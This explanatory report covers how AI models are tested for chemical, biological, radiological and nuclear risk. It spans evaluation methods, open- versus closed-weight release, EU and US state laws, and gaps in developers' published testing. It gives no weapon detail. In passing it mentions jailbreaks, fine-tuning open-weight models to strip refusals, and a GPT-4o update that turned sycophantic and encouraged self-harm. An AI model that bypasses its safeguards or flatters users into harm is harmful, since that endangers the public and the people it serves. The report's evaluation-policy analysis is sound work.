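# Which AI models are tested for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: open-weight models, closed models, and closed models released later

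## What these evaluations measure and why access to the weights matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Some of these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. AI companies run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. Building such a weapon takes expertise that few people have, and the worry is that a model that can explain a procedure or diagnose a failed experiment might supply some of it.

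*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with over 100 contributing experts, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. How much the models add to the overall danger is still very uncertain, because a would-be attacker also has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult work by hand.

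### Weights and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Producing them is the expensive part of building a model, but they are cheap to copy, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model stays on servers belonging to the developer or a partner, and outsiders send it text and get text back. Open-weight models are often called "open source", but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that this tends to overstate how open they are, because many developers publish the weights but not the training data. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, meaning train it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. For CBRN risk, the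 most important distinction is whether the weights have left the developer's control.

Developers use two kinds of safeguards. Model-level safeguards are refusals trained into the weights. System-level safeguards are the filters that screen a hosted model's questions and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and the power to close accounts. If someone asks a hosted chatbot for help with a weapon, a filter may block the question before it reaches the model, the model may refuse, a second filter may block the answer, and the company may ban the user. Someone who downloads the same model faces only the trained refusals.

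Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that nobody can reliably attribute a closed product's behaviour to the language model inside it, because hidden instructions, filters and other components also shape the output. A tester who gets a refusal from a hosted service may not know which component produced it, or whether the model could have given a dangerous answer.

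### Three kinds of test

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, sorts the tests into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

Automated assessments give a model questions or tasks and score the results with little human labour. LAB-Bench, for example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about biology research, some of which involve interpreting a figure. Other assessments are agent tasks, in which the model has to complete a job with several steps. Testers can repeat these assessments cheaply and run them on many models, so the results are the easiest kind of evidence to compare. But they measure only the model, while a real project also involves a person who has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and recover from mistakes. A model can also sometimes reach the right answer to a multiple-choice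 question by a shortcut.

In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities, often by posing as an adversary. In a harmless example, a biologist might ask the model to plan a routine experiment, then judge whether the plan would work and whether the model can tell a promising idea from a poor one. Specialists can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed question set does not allow, but the result depends heavily on who the specialists are and what resources they have. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, add that red-teaming can prove a dangerous ability exists without showing that the model makes a systematic difference to non-experts. Testers need a comparison group to show that.

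Human uplift trials measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks, the first of which was to dilute a food dye accurately with a pipette. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the three harder tasks that formed the core of the trial, compared with 6.6% in the group without it.

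That result doesn't prove the models were no use, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a lot of help). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills best by watching someone.

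Trials done on a screen have produced quite different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley compared novices on written and computer-based biology tasks. By Zhang's account, those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with ordinary internet search. The two findings are compatible because answering a question about a procedure and carrying it out are separate skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

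All three kinds of test share a limitation that more funding would not remove. Researchers cannot have volunteers build a weapon, so they substitute harmless tasks that require similar skills, or ask experts to grade plans that nobody will carry out. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That may be slightly too strong for uplift trials, which can at least set an upper bound on how much a model helps. The pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues probably rules out a gain above 2.6-fold, but only for novices, the tasks tested and the models of summer 2025.

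### Capability thresholds

Companies give test results consequences by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger precautions. OpenAI has a "High" capability level, Anthropic has AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. Some laws also use thresholds.

Developers often take precautions before anyone has shown that a model has reached a risk threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level in 2025. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but it could not rule out that further testing would show this. OpenAI likewise described its safeguards for ChatGPT Agent as precautionary.

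How much uplift counts as material is partly a matter of convention. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, count uplift as material only if the improvement in some expert-scored measure of a plan is statistically significant and is at least 10% of that measure's scale. The improvement must meet both conditions when people write a plan from scratch and again when they revise an existing one. A threshold of 5% or 20% could lead to a different conclusion from the same data.

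Several of the precautions that these thresholds trigger, such as stronger filters on questions and answers, are applied to the system around the model, so a developer can enforce them only if it hosts the model. If a model crosses the same threshold before its weights are published, the developer has no equivalent precaution except to weaken the model or not publish it.

### What changes when the weights are public

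*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluation found the update excessively sycophantic and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August, the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which was soon getting more than 3 million downloads a month. If a similar problem had turned up in that model, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it. Hosting sites can take down a model's page, which deters casual users but doesn't remove the copies people already have. The developer can release a repaired version, but nobody has to install it.

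Releasing the weights also limits the developer's ability to monitor use. The developer of a hosted model can check who its customers are, look for worrying patterns and ban accounts. When people run a model on their own machines, the developer cannot see their requests or cut off their access. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence prohibited.

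Users of an open-weight model can also switch off any filter that comes with the download and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident, too, while adapting a model to ordinary work. Further training can add abilities that the original model lacked, which is why some testers try malicious fine-tuning themselves before release.

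Closed models are also vulnerable. People regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, but the developer can usually respond to them. Thieves might also steal the weights, which would leave the developer in much the same position as if it had published them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

### What open weights are good for

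The properties that make open weights hard to control also make them useful, most clearly for research. Companies change and retire their closed models on their own schedule. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the work on them. A researcher who has saved a model's weights can keep studying the same version and can examine its internal workings, which a closed service does not permit. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety studies of a near-frontier model possible. For CBRN testing, an outside group can examine an open-weight model without filters and without asking the developer for access.

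Privacy is a more everyday benefit. A clinic that wants help with medical notes can run a model on its own computers, so patient records never reach another company.

Open weights also help organisations that cannot afford the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to train a leading model. A university or small company can adapt published weights to a minority language or specialised trade that the large developers neglect. That gives customers alternatives and reduces the concentration of power over AI in a few companies. The monetary value of these benefits is unclear. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but this covers open-source software in general, and they acknowledge that direct evidence on open-weight AI is limited.

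Bengio and colleagues suggest that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. That seems reasonable, but it assumes someone has established which models those are.

### Five choices that set an evaluation's scope

The scope of a CBRN evaluation consists of five choices: which models to test, for which hazards, in which version, against what comparison and when. Hong and colleagues reported all five for their trial, which ran from June to August 2025. They tested models from three companies on biology only, with safety classifiers switched off, and used internet access as the comparison. Many public statements about safety testing are less specific.

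An imaginary company releases a model named Alder and truthfully announces that CBRN testing produced "no concerning results".

The company tested the largest Alder model but not the two others it released on the same day, a smaller one and one specialised for scientific work. Customers reasonably assume that the announcement covers all the Alder models.

The tests were about biology, which is a common emphasis. Bengio and colleagues note that chemical risks have received less attention than biological ones. Testing only biology can miss other risks. In a study of 527 non-experts across all four hazards, Gupta and colleagues found material uplift from a pre-release model only in the radiological part, while biology showed the least cause for concern. Because the team had tested beyond biology, the developer could add safeguards and retest, and the uplift then fell below the threshold.

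Alder's testers used the product as customers would get it, with refusals and filters on, and scored each refusal as a failure to help. They therefore measured how well the safeguards worked that week. They did not test a helpful-only version, which is made to answer without refusing, so Alder's capabilities remain unknown.

The company compared novices using Alder with novices using other chatbots and found little difference. That is a sensible way to assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. It doesn't show whether Alder helps people more than a web search does, because the other chatbots may help a good deal too. It also doesn't cover trained scientists, who might get different help from the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise.

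Testing of Alder finished in March. In June the company connected the model to web search and laboratory software, and in September it trained the model further on scientific papers. The following spring, when a successor was already on sale, the company published Alder's weights. The March announcement was still on its website and remained accurate for the filtered service the testers had used, but the March testing had not covered any of these later changes.

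## Rules that decide which models must be tested

The company behind the imaginary Alder models chose which of them to test. In some places, laws limit that choice. A law may cover a model because its training used a great deal of computing power, its developer has high revenue, the model is unusually capable, or the developer is about to put it on a particular market. Where no law applies, the developer follows its own policy.

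The European Union requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to publish and follow a document explaining how they handle severe risks, so a model can be covered by these states' laws without being tested.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. For a language model, a common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the individual weights) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six:

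compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is just over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about an eighth of the 10²⁶ that the three US states use. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the estimate counts only those. If this model activated 30 billion parameters for each token, the figure would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds.

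*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute has become the usual first filter for deciding which models need closer oversight. Its main advantage is that developers know it earlier than a model's test scores. They have to reserve computing power well in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will exceed the compute threshold, according to Recital 112 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page).

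### The EU's duty to test

The AI Act puts the most advanced general-purpose models in a category called "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as of July 2026, lists two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. With this test alone, a developer would have to evaluate a model to find out whether the Act required an evaluation, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities.

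The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This matters for models below the compute threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says some of these may pose systemic risk too, for example because they reach many people or because of scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

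A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition, or once it knows that the model will. The developer may argue at the same time that the model doesn't belong in the category, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the EU market, regardless of where the company is based or how much revenue it has.

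The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content as obligations for developers of general-purpose models. Article 53 of the Act exempts open-source models from the documentation if the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model and the developer publishes the weights along with information about the architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which developers must evaluate whether or not the weights are public.

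Article 55 requires a company to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the detail on CBRN. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, but a company that declines to sign it must still evaluate the model and show compliance some other way.

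Companies that sign the code must always assess four named risks, including CBRN. The code defines CBRN risk as enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they could do. A signatory that tested only for biological risk would therefore cover only part of the CBRN risk.

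Signatories must complete the full assessment before they put the model on the market. After that, they run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, such as a date, an amount of compute or a change in who has access. Under the code, independent outside evaluators should also take part in the full assessment, unless the signatory has searched and found nobody qualified or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

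### The US states' duty to publish

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its main duties for large developers do not apply until January 2028.

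The three laws share most of their wording. AGORA's copy of the Californian law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

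The laws cover catastrophic risk, which includes a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They exclude information that is already public in much the same form, but only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a developer can't excuse an answer because a rival's chatbot would also give it.

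Large frontier developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they set capability thresholds, assess models against those thresholds and use outside evaluators. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also summarise the risk assessments they did under the framework and the results.

None of the three laws prescribes a CBRN test, a passing score or a minimum length of testing. They require each company to comply with its own framework. If a company commits in its framework to a biology evaluation before every major release, skipping one could bring a penalty of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. Skipping an evaluation is much less likely to be a violation if the company committed only to consider one.

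Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied and whether its internal controls work. The audit could reveal that a company never ran a test it had promised, but the auditor doesn't have to test any model.

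The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer by combining the 10²⁶ line with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes an amendment that replaced the training cost with the $500 million revenue line. This change excludes a company that spends heavily on a model before it has many customers.

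The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, because the leading developers will operate in those states anyway. This is probably true for disclosure, but a national standard for testing would require much more.

Other official guidance is voluntary. NIST AI 800-1, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology first issued as a draft in 2024, advises developers on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, is also voluntary and includes help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among its risks. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services are binding and require security assessments of some services, but they deal mainly with the content those services produce.

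### When an earlier result carries over

Developers release new versions every few months and can't repeat every test each time, so they need a rule for when an old result will do. For models in the EU's systemic-risk category, the code of practice supplies one. A model may count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
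2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. There is no known difference between the two, in design, abilities, tools or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially.

If the company had fully assessed its largest Alder model, the smaller one would probably qualify, as long as it scored lower on biology and chemistry benchmarks and had the same tools and safeguards. The version specialised for scientific work probably would not, because it is designed to score better in those subjects. Models are compared separately for each risk, so the company could rely on earlier work for a model's CBRN risk and still need to run new tests for cyberattacks.

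If a model qualifies, the company no longer needs independent outside evaluators for it and doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to it after release. The company also doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

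A new model could be judged safe by comparison with an older reference model that nobody had examined closely. A model qualifies as a reference if it has gone through the full assessment or if it was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. In the second case, the developer must know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, but the model need not have had a thorough CBRN evaluation.

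The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than that, so most derivative models don't create a new duty to test.

Companies' own frameworks have used different rules. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new evaluations with every sixfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute is training compute adjusted upward for more efficient training methods. Anthropic's October 2024 policy began with a preliminary assessment. A model then needed comprehensive testing if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model tested that way, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.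 Otherwise, the earlier result still applied.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 relied more on judgement. It covered any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that the company's existing safeguards report did not address. This rule is more flexible and can catch a small model that turns out to be surprisingly good at chemistry. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the company applied it correctly, whereas someone could check a fourfold increase.

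*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The scores cover only what the frameworks commit companies to, so a company may test more than it promises. Aviation and nuclear power are also demanding standards for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%. The paper also found that some revisions to the frameworks had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

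The finding most relevant to the state laws is that most companies' frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues also say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53. The law's main mechanism, holding companies to their own frameworks, may therefore be weakest against the companies with the vaguest ones.

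Companies face some pressure to adopt common rules. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, has published a template framework that companies can copy, with a section on "similarly safe or safer" models. A company that adopted this section would bring the EU code's approach to carry-over into its own policy.

### A developer with $105 million in revenue

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws.

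Z.ai's revenue matters only if the company is a frontier developer. CAISI gives no figure for training compute. If no Z.ai model has passed 10²⁶ operations, or is on course to, the company has no duties under any of the three laws. If one has, or is on course to, Z.ai's duties would depend on its size, as follows.

| Duty under the state laws | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
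|---|---|---|
| Basic report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Published framework | No | Yes (Illinois from 2028) |
| Summaries of risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | New York and Illinois |
| Yearly independent audit | No | Illinois, from 2028 |
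| Civil penalties for breaking these rules | No | Yes |

The basic report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but nothing about CBRN testing. California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers at frontier developers of any size.

Affiliates' revenue could change the answer. The laws also count the revenue of any company that controls Z.ai, that Z.ai controls, or that has the same controlling owner. They don't count the revenue of an investor without control. The affiliates would need combined revenue of more than $395 million to put the group over the threshold. CAISI doesn't describe Z.ai's affiliates, so their revenue needs checking before anyone relies on the $105 million figure alone.

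Z.ai's status could also change as its revenue grows. CAISI reports that this revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would be $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028. Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, Z.ai would first count as a large frontier developer in 2029.

The New York, California and Illinois laws don't exempt foreign companies such as Z.ai, which is based in Beijing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably fits that description, because anyone in New York can download it and run it there. California's law has no comparable clause, and Illinois uses similar wording only in its registration rule for large developers. A state would still find it difficult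 to get a report from a company with no office or staff there, and at its present size Z.ai wouldn't face the civil penalties anyway.

Based on what CAISI reports, Z.ai has no duty under these laws to publish a framework or summarise any CBRN testing, unless its affiliates have substantial revenue. Under EU law, however, Z.ai has to evaluate GLM-5.2 if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations and the company has placed it on the EU market. That duty applies however small Z.ai's revenue is and even though the model's weights are public. CAISI doesn't say how much compute the training took.

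### The case for thresholds and the case against

The practical argument for thresholds is that good CBRN testing is expensive. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, by people with a doctorate or comparable experience. It also expects outside evaluators. A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues needs a large group of volunteers as well. If every developer had to test on that scale, a university group might never release its small model for a minority language, even though the tests would almost certainly find nothing. In SB 53, California's legislature similarly said that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

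Thresholds also make it harder for developers to exempt their own models from testing. Steven Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, calls for mandatory testing in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025). He wants the law to use objective inputs, such as compute or data, to specify which models must be tested, so that developers cannot decide for themselves which of their models count as "frontier".

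The objection is that these inputs are a poor guide to danger. Raman and colleagues call even measured capability an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is a less direct one. Training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Adler's example is DeepSeek, which in January 2025 roughly matched the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A rule written to cover this year's leading models can miss equally capable ones that cost much less to train a year or two later.

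Lawmakers anticipated that these rules would need updating. The Commission can amend the EU's threshold, and from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. But the department can't change the definitions itself, and new models are likely to come out before either process is finished. California's SB 53 also states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

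Specialised models are a bigger gap, because changing the compute threshold wouldn't close it. The state laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so they probably wouldn't cover a tool trained solely on biological data. Raman and colleagues warn that smaller specialised tools may cause significant harm, especially in combination with general models.

The compute threshold is easier to defend than the revenue threshold. Compute is a crude measure, but it is somewhat related to what a model can do, and developers know it in advance. Revenue mostly shows which developers can afford to comply, so it is a sensible basis for setting penalties or deciding who pays for a yearly audit. But low revenue is a bad reason to leave a highly capable model untested.

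It would probably be better to start with a short, automated CBRN screen, which any developer could run if its model scored near the top on public science benchmarks, whatever the developer's revenue. Only models that scored high on the screen would need more expensive tests involving specialists or human trials. The developer wouldn't always have to pay. For example, CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running the model on its own cloud servers.

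## Which models developers test, and for which hazards

The law leaves most choices about testing to developers, so their own publications are the best evidence of what they test. A company that releases a major model usually publishes a system card (or model card) describing the model and the company's safety tests. The longest cards exceed 100 pages, but it can still be hard to tell from a card whether anyone tested the model on radiological weapons, for example.

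### Coverage in 2026

The table below covers four models from 2026. It draws on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* and *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (both 2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (which is not Anthropic's newest model), and *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026). "Not tested" means the developer says it did not test for that hazard. "No published test found" is a weaker claim, because the developer may have tested privately.

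| Model | Weights | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Automated tests, simulated laboratory work, expert red-teaming | Joint rating with biology; test headings mention only biology | Not a tracked category | Not a tracked category | Rating, scores, summary of red-teaming |
| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind-6 | Closed | Eight tests | No published test found | Not a tracked category | Not a tracked category | A section on each test |
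| Anthropic Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed | Automated and human-run tests | Joint judgement with biology | Outside the "CB" thresholds | Outside the "CB" thresholds | Judgement against two thresholds |
| Apertus 1.5 | Open | Not tested by hand; some multiple-choice questions | Manual tests; some multiple-choice questions | Within the manual tests' scope; no separate result | Not tested | Summary of manual tests, one benchmark score |

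Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers appear in a second table further down, which dates from 2025 and describes older models.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks as one category and gave GPT-6.2 Astra a single rating for both. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the rating was "High", one step below "Critical". But the headings for the capability tests refer only to "High biological capabilities" and "Critical biological capabilities".

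The biology tests vary, and some go well beyond exam questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights several new ones, including Bio-Probe. For this test, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results from seven academics. The results were unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. The model reads a hypothesis and the background to an experiment, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis.

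In another test, from Sequitur Research, the model worked through a simulation of a laboratory project on three harmless organisms. The project would take weeks in real life, and the model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without help. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result.

OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as someone with little specialist knowledge might, and concluded that the model was weak at devising new biological threats. OpenAI withheld the specifics because publishing them could be dangerous. An outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), also covered only biology.

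Anthropic used to set thresholds for "CBRN" weapons, but for Mythos 5.1 it used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its card for Claude Opus 5 also uses the heading "CB evaluations".

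Once a model has reached the lower threshold, CB-1, its developer has less reason to keep testing for it. Anthropic already treats several of its models as CB-1. Its assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore concentrated on whether the model could replace expert researchers or speed up their work, according to an outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination*. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of, from May 2026, is another biology task, designing RNA sequences. Chemical weapons that have existed for decades fall under CB-1, and Anthropic already assumes that the model could help with those.

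### What a "CBRN" label can cover

OpenAI's card for GPT-Rosalind-6, its model for life-science research, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", but all eight are about biology. They include tests on laboratory protocols, virology and protein function. OpenAI also tested the model on medicinal chemistry, but reported those results in a separate part of the card on beneficial capabilities. The card therefore shows how useful the model's chemistry might be for making medicines, but not how the model performs on questions about chemical weapons.

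There was a similar mismatch at Anthropic in 2025. That July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a comparison of seven developers. Under "Bio + Chem", Anthropic's entry for Claude Opus 4 reads "Yes ('CBRN')". The entry lists ten tests, and every one with a stated subject is about biology. In November, the institute recorded that Anthropic had no internal or external tests of chemical risk for its next major model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

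These entries show only what Anthropic published. Nuclear tests run with a government might not appear, because the results would probably be secret. Still, someone who read only the label would expect published evidence on four hazards, and these entries include it for only one.

Google DeepMind's "CBRN" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate, because the company tested for all four hazards, though not equally. For biology, it used both multiple-choice benchmarks and open-ended questions from experts. For chemistry, the Future of Life Institute lists only multiple-choice questions, which show whether a model knows facts but not whether it can help someone solve a practical problem. For radiological and nuclear risks, experts qualitatively assessed the model's answers to open-ended questions, so nobody can compare the results with another model's score.

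A developer could avoid this confusion by writing one line for each hazard, giving the type of test and the result. If it had not tested for radiological risk, it would state that on the radiological line.

### What surveys found in 2025

Several groups surveyed developers' publications in 2025. In a June review for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight companies' model cards. They found nothing published about biological testing by four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek), though these companies may have tested without publishing the results.

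The other four differed widely in how much they tested. Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Automatically graded benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Companies also used private tests that their rivals could not run, so nobody knew, for example, how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial of whether a model helps people plan to acquire a bioweapon.

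Even that trial was hard to interpret. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, or 125%, which is impossible on an ordinary percentage scale. Ho and Berg acknowledge that the scale may go above 100%, but Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the marking scheme. They concluded that the tests in use were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in taking precautions because nobody could rule out that possibility.

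The Future of Life Institute's two comparisons show how the picture changed over the next few months:

| Developer | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4: ten tests, mainly biology | Claude Sonnet 4.5: biology only |
| OpenAI | o3: four biology tests | GPT-5: six groups of biology tests |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: three public benchmarks and expert questions | Same model; all four hazards |
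| Meta | Llama 4: says it tested, gives no details | Same model; still no details |
| xAI | Grok 3: no published test found | Grok 4: four benchmarks in biology and chemistry |
| DeepSeek | R1: no published test found | R1: no published test found |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | GLM-4: no published test found | GLM-4.6: no published test found |
| Alibaba | Not in the comparison | Qwen3-Max: no published test found |

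xAI changed the most, going from publishing nothing to publishing benchmark scores. The three developers without published tests in November were all Chinese, but five months earlier Mistral, a French company, and xAI, an American one, had not published tests either.

Open weights alone don't explain the pattern either. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai published little or nothing about CBRN tests of their open-weight models, but the same is true of Alibaba and its closed model, Qwen3-Max, and OpenAI tested its open-weight model, gpt-oss.

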